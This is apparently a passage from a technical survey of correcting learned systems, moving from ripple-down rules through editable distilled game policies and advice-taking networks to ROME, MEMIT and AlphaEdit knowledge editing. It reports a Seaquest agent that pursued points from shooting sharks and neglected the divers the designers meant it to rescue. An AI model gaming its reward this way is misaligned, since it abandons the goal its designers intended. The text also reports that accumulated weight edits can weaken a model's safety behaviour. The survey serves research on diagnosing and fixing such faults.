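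Gaines and Compton compared rules from three sources on 1,514 thyroid cases. The two algorithms had learned from 8,000 others.

| Source of the rules | Number of rules | Errors on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 550 | 2.8% |
| ID3, which learns decision trees | 502 | 2.71% |
| Induct | 195 | 2.31% |

The gap between the expert and Induct amounts to about seven cases. The errors may also reflect disagreement with GARVAN-ES1 more than medical mistakes. For a later experiment, Compton, Preston and colleagues obtained the diagnoses of nearly 22,000 cases from the same archive by running them through that system.

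Relearning discards every rule the expert wrote but can preserve their effects. Induct took 154 seconds to learn 174 rules from all 9,514 cases, and these rules gave the recorded diagnosis for every case. A correction therefore survives this kind of relearning if the case behind it is in the data with the right diagnosis. If the case is missing, the new tree may repeat the old mistake. For a laboratory that plans to relearn its rules, the cornerstone cases therefore matter more than the rules attached to them.

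Relearning also needs plenty of data. In the thyroid comparison that Menzies reviews, the expert's rules made far fewer errors than ID3's when only hundreds of cases were available, and ID3 matched them at about 5,000. Menzies adds that people who have written rules and defended them against critics may not let an algorithm rewrite them all. Experts also introduce new features as they write rules, which an algorithm working from a fixed list can't do. Gaines and Compton suggest writing rules by hand first and relearning the tree once the features are settled and there are enough cases.

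A tree can become less accurate even if nobody edits it, because the cases change. Gaines and Compton divided 43,472 thyroid cases from 1979 to 1990 into eight successive blocks and learned a tree from each. The tree from the earliest block was wrong on 4.3% of cases in the next block and on 14.1% in the fifth. They link the biggest disruption, in 1984, to changes in hospital procedures.

### The hospital system that ended PEIRS

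PEIRS ended because the hospital installed a new information system that could not send it cases or receive its comments, not because of relearning or a change in the patients. About 2,000 rules went out of use at once, although nobody had overwritten any of them. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that connecting to the laboratory's information system is still a major issue whenever Pacific Knowledge Systems installs its software.

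Ripple-down rules can also transfer behaviour from an old system to its replacement. Erudine, a company that rebuilt old business software, recorded cases and the old system's outcome for each. A business analyst then wrote rules until the new system produced the same outcomes.

### Rules on top of a learned model

Ripple-down rules can also correct a system that nobody could edit by hand. *Paul Compton's home page* describes them as a wrapper around another system, which may be a machine-learned model. The model's answer serves as the default conclusion and stands unless a rule overrides it. Experts add a rule when they find an error.

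Ho, Compton and colleagues used such a wrapper in 2009 to improve the detection of duplicate invoices. In 2023, Guan, Compton and colleagues applied one to a model that assesses credit risk. Their experts wrote rules for training cases that the model had misclassified because it had seen too few similar examples. *Publications, Paul Compton* also lists 2012 work on improving systems that extract names and facts from text.

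Hand-written and learned rules can complement each other. Richards describes an email system whose hand-written rules were more precise than its learned ones but covered fewer messages. The system performed better overall when it tried the hand-written rules first. IBM researchers compared ripple-down rules with learned methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All the methods did about equally well on addresses from the area the training data came from, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from across India.

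Like other edits outside the weights, rules in a wrapper survive retraining. As long as a rule tests features of the case itself, its cornerstone case keeps the corrected answer whatever the new model produces. But after retraining, the model may misjudge an invoice that it used to get right and that no rule covers. No cornerstone case will reveal the mistake, because that invoice never needed a correction. A rule that is too general can also keep overriding the model on cases the model has since learned to judge correctly.

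## Game-playing policies corrected by hand

A ripple-down wrapper corrects some of a learned model's answers and keeps the model's answer in every case that no rule covers. Another approach replaces the model with a readable program that imitates it, which a person then edits. Researchers have tried this on video games, where they can run an edited policy as often as they like and count what changed.

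The players in these experiments are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions, and the training algorithm makes it more likely to repeat those that led to more points. Points only approximate what a game's designers intended, so a network can score well while playing in a way they did not intend.

### From a network to a short program

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues call the tree-fitting algorithm in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* INTERPRETER. Between rounds of fitting, it runs the latest tree to collect new situations, because a tree that plays slightly worse than the trained network soon gets into situations that the network avoids and that are therefore rare in recordings of its games. INTERPRETER normally fits ten trees, with 10,000 more game steps each time, and turns the best one into a Python program.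 This takes a few minutes on a laptop processor.

For Atari games, the tree works from the positions of objects rather than the pixels on the screen. A separate tool reads these positions from the console's memory, so a test in the tree can refer to the height of the ball or the position of a shark.

Each test in an ordinary decision tree compares one such feature with a fixed number, which works poorly for these games. Suppose a paddle should move up whenever the ball is above it, and heights run from 0 to 100. A tree with single-feature tests can check whether the ball is above 50 and the paddle below 50, then repeat the check at every other multiple of 10. These tests still don't determine which is higher when both are between 40 and 50. INTERPRETER also allows tests on the difference between two features, so the single test "paddle height minus ball height is below zero" makes this comparison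 directly. Differences can also show which way an object is moving, by subtracting its previous position from its present one. On the Atari games, no tree limited to single-feature tests came close to the network's score, however many tests it had.

Seaquest, a submarine game, has 172 features and so 14,706 pairwise differences, and fitting a tree to that many ran out of memory. INTERPRETER therefore first drops features that never change, such as the horizontal position of a paddle that only moves up and down. That leaves 54 features and 1,431 differences in Seaquest. Programs with 64 nodes, counting both tests and final actions, matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games.

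### One added line in Seaquest

According to its instruction manual, the goal of Seaquest is to retrieve as many treasure divers as possible. But the points come from destroying enemies, and Kohler and colleagues found that the agent got no reward for saving the divers it had collected. The trained network fought sharks and didn't bring the divers to the surface, and the program distilled from it played the same way.

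The researchers added one line at the top of the 32-node program:

`if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"`

The condition should hold once the submarine has picked up a diver, and the action sends the submarine towards the surface. The share of runs in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

The line is easy to read, and its likely side effect is easy to see. The program checks the line's condition first and, while it holds, skips all other tests, including the ones that decide when to fire. A submarine with a diver on board therefore no longer shoots at sharks or steers around them. The line overrides the entire program, whereas a ripple-down exception affects only cases that one existing rule used to decide. Returning "UPFIRE", which the program already uses elsewhere, might have kept some of the shooting.

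The rescue rate doesn't measure any of this. It also counts a run with one rescued diver the same as a run with ten. A fuller test would count the divers rescued, the points scored and the lives lost.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. One program that INTERPRETER distilled for the game has only six conditional lines and scored 15.5, where a perfect game gives 21. One of the six lines tests the height of the opponent's paddle. That paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights are 99.9% correlated, so in an ordinary game the program can use the paddle's height almost as well as the ball's.

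Delfosse and others had earlier built a variation of Pong in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Many policies that play ordinary Pong well do badly in it. Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in their program, after which its performance no longer dropped in the variation and it played the ordinary game as well as before. Delfosse and others had dealt with the same fault by hiding the opponent and training a new network.

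More games of ordinary Pong would hardly have exposed the fault, since the two versions of the program make nearly the same moves in them. Somebody had to suspect that the policy depended on the opponent and then build a game in which this mattered. A readable program makes the dependence easier to suspect because the opponent's name appears in the code. A ranking of features by importance helps less. For a small Pong program, the distance between the player's paddle and the ball ranked first, which makes the policy look sound.

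The correlation also limits what the program reveals about the network. If the two heights almost never differ in the data, the tree-fitting step has little basis for choosing between them, and it could pick the opponent's height even if the network followed the ball. To find out what the network relies on, a tester has to run the network itself against the motionless opponent.

### Policies that a small program can't imitate

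An edit is only useful if the program plays well enough to replace the network. In Tennis, where the players also move towards and away from the net, programs with up to 64 nodes played worse than the network. Kohler and colleagues noticed that the network used different strategies on the upper and lower sides of the court, a structure the tree-fitting algorithm had failed to find. They distilled a 32-node program for each side and wrote a line of code by hand that chooses between them by checking which player is higher on the screen. The combination played better than a single program of 32 or 64 nodes.

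The programs controlled the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Swimmer as well as the networks did, but couldn't control Walker2d, which walks on two legs, or Hopper, which jumps on one. A program distilled from a human expert's rule for fertilising maize chose exactly the same actions as the rule. Simpler policies can be distilled into shorter programs.

Editors are also limited to the listed features. If the list for Seaquest leaves out the oxygen gauge, nobody can write a line that makes the submarine surface when oxygen runs low. The pathologists in the previous section could introduce a new feature while writing a rule, but in a game a programmer would first have to extend the tool that reads the objects.

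### People reading and editing the trees

Nineteen machine-learning practitioners rated Pong policies written as an INTERPRETER program, polynomial equations, a long list of rules and a set of logical formulas, using scales from 0 to 10. The INTERPRETER program got the highest ratings for explainability, interpretability, trust and how easily people thought they could correct it. But the questionnaire included the instruction "You do not have to carefully read them" about the policies. The ratings are therefore first impressions from people who write code for a living, and participants didn't have to correct a policy before rating how easy it would be to correct.

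Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, had people edit an AI partner's decision tree. The 50 participants played Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soups. In one version of the study, participants could inspect the AI's tree after a round, change it on screen and play again. The tree's tests are yes-or-no questions about the kitchen, and its actions are whole tasks such as fetching an onion, which keeps the tree small.

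Reinforcement learning had produced this tree directly, without imitating a network. During training, each test outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the algorithm can adjust the test in small steps. A conversion then turns the output into a plain yes or no. The researchers trained large trees, which learn more easily, and removed branches that no situation could reach or that repeated an earlier test.

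Teams improved when the participant could edit the tree, and they did better than teams with a readable tree that nobody could change. Teams with a neural network as the partner did better still, but all of them scored below a simple hand-written strategy for cooperating. The likely reason is that people started from weak policies. In a kitchen designed to reward cooperation, two scripted cooks who shared ingredients scored 408, and two who worked separately scored 306. Networks trained with an established method scored about the same as the cooks who worked separately. Participants with an editable tree therefore had to repair a partner that had learned to work alone, and a few changes between rounds could fix only part of the problem.

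A language model can apparently also propose such edits. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) revises an Overcooked tree branch by branch and records the branch, the old behaviour and the expected effect of each change. One branch always predicted that an empty-handed teammate would fetch an onion. The revised branch predicts that the teammate will fetch a dish if soup is ready and no pot needs onions. Anyone checking the edit can see from such a record which situations to replay.

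### What happens when the network is distilled again

Kohler and colleagues edited the programs but not the networks. They didn't test what happens to an edit if someone trains the network further or distils it again, so what follows is inferred from how the algorithm works. In Seaquest, the network still fights sharks and ignores its divers. A new distillation takes every action from that network, so the new program would probably leave the divers under water too. Collecting situations with the edited program wouldn't prevent this, because the network would still supply the action for each one. In Pong, the opponent and the ball would be as hard to tell apart as before, so the new tree could again use either one. Nobody has measured how often the faults return.

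The Seaquest correction would also be easier to repeat than the Pong one. The Seaquest line refers to nothing else in the program, so an engineer could paste it at the top of any new version that receives the same features. The Pong edit changed a word inside a particular test, but a new tree might use the opponent's height in another place, in several places or nowhere. Deleting the opponent's position from the list of features before fitting the tree would be safer, because then no version could depend on it.

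### Advice compiled into a network

Richard Maclin and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin put a person's corrections into a game-playing agent's neural network and let training continue. In their 1996 paper, *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, an observer watches the agent play and occasionally writes a suggestion in a simple programming language.

The agent learns by Q-learning. Its network takes in the current situation and estimates a utility for every action, meaning the total reward that should follow:

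*r*(*t*) + *γr*(*t* + 1) + *γ*²*r*(*t* + 2) + …

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at step *t*, and *γ*, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. After each move, training shifts the estimate for the action taken towards the reward received plus *γ* times the best estimate for the new situation.

Course slides by Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, on an earlier conference version of the work, give an example of the advice. In plain English it reads:

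> **If** an enemy is near and to the west, and an obstacle is near and to the north,
> **then** move east, and after that move north.

A compiler turns this into extra hidden units, which are small calculating elements between the network's inputs and outputs. The first new unit has to be active only if both conditions hold. One way to arrange this is to give each condition a weight of 4 and the unit a threshold of 6. The unit's output is then

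1 / (1 + e^−(4*c*₁ + 4*c*₂ − 6)),

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The output is 0.88 if both hold and 0.12 if only one does. A link from this unit to the output for moving east raises the estimated utility of that move.

The second step of the advice needs memory. Another new unit receives the first unit's value from one step earlier, along with the agent's last action. If the first unit was active and the agent moved east, the new unit becomes active and raises the utility of moving north. The compiler handles loops in a similar way.

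Once these units are inserted, training can strengthen, adjust or cancel their weights like any others. Maclin and Shavlik relied on this to deal with bad advice. Suppose a rule wrongly recommends moving east in a situation where an enemy then catches the agent, which loses 1 point. The advice unit's output is 0.88 and its link to the output for moving east has a weight of 2. If nothing else contributes, the estimated utility is 1.76, but the true value is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first capture lowers the weight by 0.1 × 2.76 × 0.88, or about 0.24. If training changes only this link, the weight falls below zero after 13 captures, and the advice unit then lowers the estimated utility of moving east.

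This works because the agent follows the bad advice and does worse as a result. Mistaken advice *against* an action would probably last longer, because an agent that rarely tries the action gets little evidence that the advice is wrong.

### How much of the advice remained

The test game takes place on a 7 by 7 grid with obstacles, enemies and rewards to collect. A game ends after 500 steps or when an enemy captures the agent, according to *Paper Review #5* (Gustafson, 2000), a student's review of the conference version. Agents played 1,000 games, received one of four sets of advice and played 2,000 more. A comparison group played 3,000 games without advice. Nandivada reproduces the results.

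| Advice | Average total reward | Enemies eliminated | Rewards collected | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| Eliminating enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| When surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

All four sets helped on every measure, so a general improvement is weak evidence that a particular rule survived. The differences between the advised agents are stronger evidence. Those advised on eliminating enemies eliminated 0.44 per game, while no other group got above 0.30, and those advised on what to do when surrounded survived longest. The agents' play therefore still reflected the subject of their advice after 2,000 games of further training. The figures don't measure how often an agent still made the exact move a rule called for, so we can't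 tell from them whether a rule survived intact or training had largely rewritten it.

The researchers also tried giving the advice before any training, after 1,000 games and after 2,000, and the agents ended up with about the same reward in each case. If more training steadily weakened the advice's effect, agents advised at the start should have lost more of the benefit, but they apparently didn't. Gustafson called the improvements minor and suspected that the extra units might need more training.

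Bad advice is harder to assess. Maclin and Shavlik state their main result for good advice, and the conference version relied on training to remove bad advice. Later work from the same group also relied on training, but with a different mechanism. Torrey, Walker and colleagues used a method that fits the agent's estimates to both its experience and the advice. The method penalises departures from either, so the agent can refine or even discard advice that its experience contradicts. Other researchers let the influence of advice fade on a fixed schedule. Good advice should fade slowly and bad advice quickly, but the designers usually don't know in advance which kind they have.

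In all these methods, which advice stays depends on reward. This works when a rule helps the agent earn more reward, as it did on the grid. The Seaquest correction is different because the reward was at fault. If someone compiled "go up with a diver on board" into the Seaquest network and continued training on the game's points, every trip to the surface would take time from shooting and earn nothing for the rescue. Training would probably remove the rule, as it removes bad advice. To keep it, the engineers would have to add a reward for rescued divers or put the rule outside the part of the system that training can change.

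### Trees that start from human rules

A network with compiled advice is still mostly unreadable. Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, instead turn a person's whole decision tree into a trainable network with the same shape. Each test becomes

*D* = σ(*α*(*w* · *x* − *c*)),

where *x* is the list of features, *w* sets how much each one counts, *c* is the threshold and σ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. The factor *α* controls how sharp the test is.

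The example is a cart that has to keep a pole balanced. A person says, "If the cart is right of centre, move left, otherwise move right." The cart's position is the first of four features and the centre is at 0, so *w* starts as (1, 0, 0, 0) and *c* as 0. With *α* = 1 and the cart at position 2, *D* is 0.88, so the agent moves left with 88% probability. The agent usually follows the rule from the first game, but it sometimes tries the other action.

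Training can then change every one of these numbers. If the second entry of *w* moves from 0 to 0.5, the test no longer depends on position alone, and the sentence the person wrote no longer describes it. The tree can also grow. The algorithm trains a deeper copy alongside the original. If one of the original's end points now gives the two actions similar probabilities, say 50% left and 50% right, and the copy has learned a test that separates them, the algorithm adds that test to the original. The added test resembles a ripple-down exception, but training also keeps changing the rule above it.

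In a wildfire simulation, people without special training built trees from a menu of checks and actions. Their agents started with over 80% more expected reward than the comparison agents and were still over 60% ahead after training. On a StarCraft II task, a tree with six tests gave the agent a good start, while a network of the same shape with random values achieved little. Silva and Gombolay also deliberately reversed the signs of randomly chosen weights, thresholds and actions in some starting trees. On the cart and on a simulated moon landing, the method still worked well despite these errors.

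These comparisons measure reward, which can rise whether training keeps the human rules or replaces them. The sabotage test gives some reason to doubt that the rules survive, because training that can recover from a reversed rule can presumably also reverse a correct one that earns no reward. Because the tree's layout is fixed, it would be fairly easy to measure how well the rules survive. A tester could give the original and trained trees the same situations, count how often they choose the same action, and see which weights and thresholds changed in the branches where they disagree.

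## Changing single facts in a language model's weights

Silva and Gombolay's trees contain tests that a person can find and compare before and after training, but a language model doesn't, so an engineer who wants to correct one fact first has to decide which of its billions of weights to change. Locate-then-edit methods pick one weight matrix, or a few, usually in the middle layers, and calculate the change with a formula. One of the best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022.

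### Where a fact seems to be

Meng and colleagues chose the place to edit with an experiment called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle", and recorded all the activations. Then they ran the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering correctly. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one recorded activation and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

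Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of the small network that processes each token separately recovered as much as 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. Meng and colleagues concluded that these networks look up facts about the subject in the middle layers, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

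Each of these networks has two matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the subject's representation into a vector *k*, the key. The second, *W*, turns the key into a value *v* = *Wk*, which the layer adds to the token's vector. ROME treats *W* as a memory of such pairs, in which the key for "Space Needle" retrieves a vector carrying the model's information about the Space Needle. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME keeps the key and changes *W* so that the key produces a different value.

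ROME computes the key by averaging the vectors that the model produces when the name follows each of 50 short random texts. To find the new value, it freezes all the weights and uses gradient descent to adjust the layer's output at the name's last token until the model answers "Paris". A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that it still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

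### Storing one new pair

Adding a matrix Δ to *W* changes the value of an old key *q* by Δ*q*. The new pair requires (*W* + Δ)*k* = *v*, or Δ*k* = *d*, where *d* = *v* − *Wk* is the gap between the new value and the present one. Many matrices satisfy this. ROME picks the one that changes the old values least, as measured by the sum of ‖Δ*q*‖² over all old keys.

Let *C* be the sum of *qq*ᵀ over the old keys, which is their covariance apart from scaling and centring. At the minimum, by the method of Lagrange multipliers, Δ*C* = *λk*ᵀ for some vector *λ*, so Δ = *λk*ᵀ*C*⁻¹. Putting this into Δ*k* = *d* gives *λ* = *d* / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*), and therefore

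Δ = *d* *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

Δ is rank-one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of the same row. Nobody has a list of the model's old keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate *C* once from a sample of Wikipedia text. After that, each edit needs only *k* and *v*.

We can do the calculation by hand with two-dimensional vectors. Let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, so that *W* maps every key to itself. Suppose we want the edited matrix to map the key (1, 0) to (0, 1). The gap *d* is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k* is 1. Δ therefore has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). This matrix maps (1, 0) to (0, 1). It still maps (0, 1), which is at a right angle to the edited key, to itself, but it now maps (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4).

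In this example, the edit moves an old key's value by *d* times that key's overlap with the edited key, which is 0.6 here, so side effects grow with the overlap. This suggests why an edit can also affect similar subjects. If a model computes similar keys for two physicists, an edit to one will also move the other's value. When *C* isn't the identity, *C*⁻¹ makes the change smaller in directions that many old keys share and larger in directions that few of them use.

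### Storing thousands of pairs

MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), stores a whole batch of facts at once. Thousands of exact requirements would probably conflict or damage the model, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains, so MEMIT minimises the squared error on the new pairs plus the squared disturbance of the old ones. If the columns of *K*₁ are the new keys and the columns of *D* their gaps, the solution is

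Δ = *DK*₁ᵀ(*C* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The scale of *C* matters here. According to *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), *C* is the average of *qq*ᵀ over random text, multiplied by 15,000, so the old knowledge has the weight of 15,000 stored keys, while each edit has the weight of one. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, giving each a roughly equal share. It edits them one at a time from the lowest up, because each edited layer alters the input of the next.

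ROME's requirement that the edited weights produce the new values exactly may matter less than this reasoning suggests. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) showed that ROME and MEMIT optimise the same objective and differ only in how strictly they enforce the new values. EMMET, the paper's batch version of ROME, keeps the exact requirement and performed much like MEMIT in batches of up to 10,000 edits.

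AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) goes further in protecting old keys. As *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) describes, the method takes a sample of keys to preserve, *K*₀, and calculates the eigenvectors of *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ. Those with eigenvalues of practically zero are directions in which the sampled keys have no component. A matrix *P* projects onto these directions, and AlphaEdit allows only weight changes of the form Δ*P*. For any sampled key *q*, *Pq* = 0, so its value stays the same however large the change is. Within this limit, the method fits the new pairs as closely as it can while penalising large changes and disturbance to earlier edits.

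Suppose AlphaEdit protects the key (0.6, 0.8) in the small example. The only free direction is then (0.8, −0.6). Leaving out the penalty on size, the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). For a single edit with *C* as the identity, the three methods give these values:

| Key | Before | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
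| (0.6, 0.8), protected by AlphaEdit | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.3, 1.1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |

MEMIT stops halfway because *C* here gives the old keys as much weight as the new one. AlphaEdit preserves the protected key exactly but changes the value of (0, 1), which ROME left unchanged. If AlphaEdit had to protect both old keys, no free direction would remain and it couldn't make the edit. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more free directions, but still a limited number.

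MEND uses a second trained network instead of a formula of this kind. The network takes the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact would use and converts it into a weight change meant for that fact alone. Memory-based editors, such as GRACE and the SERAC method mentioned earlier, leave the original weights unchanged and store corrections separately. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* that common software for serving language models can't run the parts these editors add, and that memory use and lookup time grow with the number of edits. In their tests, Llama2-7B scored zero on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, after 100 edits with GRACE, even though its original weights hadn't changed.

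### One edit at a time

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, editing one fact at a time. All three scores measure how often the model assigns a higher probability to the desired answer than to the alternative. For neighbouring subjects, the desired answer is the old one.

| GPT-2 XL | New fact | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
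| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only one of these methods that did well on all three. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning. They more often judged ROME's texts consistent with the new fact, but found them somewhat less fluent, a drawback the scores didn't capture.

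### Facts that should follow from the edit

An edit that passes these tests can still leave the model inconsistent, because ROME edits a fact in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, because ROME stores the first under the key for the Space Needle and the second under the key for Seattle.

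An edit is less likely to change answers that follow from the edited fact in several steps. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, give the example of changing the capital of France from Paris to Lyon. A consistent model would then answer every related question accordingly, but they cite four studies from 2023 and 2024 in which edited models did not. One possible reason is that a related question may not name France. If someone asks for the capital of the country where Bordeaux lies, the model may never compute the key that the engineer edited.

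An airline could correct its chatbot's answer about bereavement refunds in this way, and the chatbot might still help a customer fill in a claim after the trip. The engineer would have to list the correction's other consequences and edit or test each one. With a rule base, the engineer can at least search for the other rules that mention refunds.

The usual tests can also miss unintended changes. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added small random offsets to the input vectors of 2,000 CounterFact prompts to make 6,000 inputs close to the edited facts. They fed each input to GPT-2 XL before and after editing and scored how closely the directions of the final activations matched, with 100 meaning no change. AlphaEdit scored 67.7, MEMIT 65.3 and ROME 54.1. AlphaEdit looked better on CounterFact's own neighbouring prompts, where the score fell from 78.7% to 70.1%. But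 no sentence corresponds exactly to the offset inputs, so some of the change in activations may never lead to a wrong answer.

### Damage that builds up

Most early tests restored the original model after each edit, but an airline editing its own model would keep its edits and add more. Li and colleagues applied CounterFact edits to Llama2-7B one after another and measured its general ability along the way. The unedited model scored 45.9% on MMLU. With ROME, the score was still 44.2% after 20 edits, then fell to 27.0% after 50 and 0.1% after 100. With MEMIT, it was 44.3% after 100 edits and zero after 500.

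Guessing would give about 25% on a four-option exam, so a score near zero means the model no longer produced usable answers. In one example, the correct answer to a word problem about downloads was 366. After 50 ROME edits the model answered 9, and after 100 it kept repeating "4."

Some methods preserved the score for longer. The model still scored 45.7% after 1,000 edits with MEND, and also with PMET, a locate-then-edit method. But on a different model, Mistral-7B, 20 edits with PMET reduced the score to zero. Li and colleagues measured only general ability in these runs, not whether the edits still worked, so a method could score well by changing very little. They also applied MEMIT one fact at a time, although it was designed for batches.

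In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) identify two causes of model degradation. One is that the search for the new value goes on too long. Before editing, Llama3-8B gave the facts it knew an average probability of 49%, whereas it gave edited facts 99% with EMMET, 77% with MEMIT and 75% with AlphaEdit.

The edited matrices also keep growing. After 10,000 edits, their norm was more than ten times the original with MEMIT and about twice the original with AlphaEdit. A model's final activation is the sum of the outputs of all its layers, so a layer with a larger output has more influence on every answer. Layer 8 contributed 1% of the total before editing, 7% after AlphaEdit's edits and almost 40% after MEMIT's. The five layers that MEMIT edited together contributed 85% after its edits.

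The remedy, ENCORE, stops the search as soon as the new answer is the most probable one in all the test contexts, and adds a penalty on the size of the weight change to MEMIT's objective. After 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 88.8% of cases, compared with 49.7% for plain MEMIT. Performance on six general tasks stayed close to the original model's. These results support the diagnosis, although the edited model still passed only 60.1% of the tests on neighbouring facts.

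MEMIT's 49.7% is about what chance would produce. The test only compares the probabilities of two answers, and a model with ruined weights will give the new one the higher probability about half the time.

### AlphaEdit beyond 3,000 edits

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on up to 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan ran the published code, reproduced the main editing scores at 2,000 edits, and went on to 10,000. These are their CounterFact results, again counting how often the desired answer is the likelier one:

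| Edits | Llama3-8B, new facts | Llama3-8B, paraphrases | Llama3-8B, neighbours | GPT-J, new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 10.6% | 89.5% | 15.7% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.0% | 99.8% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.7% | 49.5% | 48.3% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 60.8% | 52.9% | 97.8% |

After 5,000 edits, Llama3-8B was at chance level on all three measures. Its general ability also began to decline at about that point. Its MMLU score fell from around 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1.

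The recovery after 5,000 edits is odd, especially GPT-J's. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is real or comes from the evaluation. All four models they tested scored between 48% and 50% on new facts at 5,000 edits, so those runs could conceivably have been faulty. The figures for Llama3-8B at 10,000 edits look more reliable, because Gupta and colleagues had independently measured 72.7%, 63.4% and 52.9% for the same method and model. The decline is therefore fairly well established, but exactly where it begins is less certain.

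Even at 2,000 edits, accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, although AlphaEdit has a proof that it leaves preserved knowledge unchanged. The proof covers the keys in the sample from which the method calculates *P*. The tested neighbours may have keys outside the directions that the sample covers, like the key (0, 1) in the small example.

How well the method works also depends on how the model is built. On Qwen2.5-3B it reached 99.8% for new facts, but on Gemma2-2B it reached only 45.3%, and on Phi-3 it changed almost nothing. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma's design is responsible, because Gemma rescales the small network's output before adding it to the token's vector, while AlphaEdit's calculation assumes that the output is added unchanged. The edited models also often produced incoherent text, but the published code has a fault in text generation, and Suresh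 and Hariharan couldn't tell how much of the incoherence came from the edits.

### Safety behaviour

Li and colleagues report that even dozens of edits can compromise a model's safety, though the effects they measured are mostly small. They used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, and ToxiGen, which tests whether it recognises hateful statements. For the chat version of Llama2-7B, 20 ROME edits lowered the TruthfulQA score from 30.2% to 29.1% and the ToxiGen score from 51.8% to 48.7%. After 50 edits, the TruthfulQA score had fallen to 25.0%, but by then ROME had also damaged the model's general ability.

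ToxiGen scores sometimes rose after the model had collapsed. Heavily edited models repeatedly scored either 43.33% or 56.67%. These values add up to 100%, so each of these models was probably giving the same answer to every question in a two-choice test.

Neither benchmark checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests. XSTest, which Suresh and Hariharan used, comes closer because it mixes requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Llama3-8B's score held steady until about 5,000 AlphaEdit edits and then dropped sharply. Its reading and exam scores fell at about the same stage, so the drop may reflect a general decline rather than a specific loss of caution. Either way, edits about fares can change how the chatbot handles dangerous requests, and tests about fares won't show the change.

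### The case for ordinary fine-tuning

All these formulas rest on the belief that plain fine-tuning is a poor way to edit. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that earlier studies used fine-tuning badly, training the model on one fact until it had memorised it, then moving to the next and never returning. Yang and colleagues split 1,000 edits to Llama3-8B into five groups and trained on them in this way. At the end, edit success was 96% on the last group but 51% on the first, because the further training for each new edit damaged the earlier ones.

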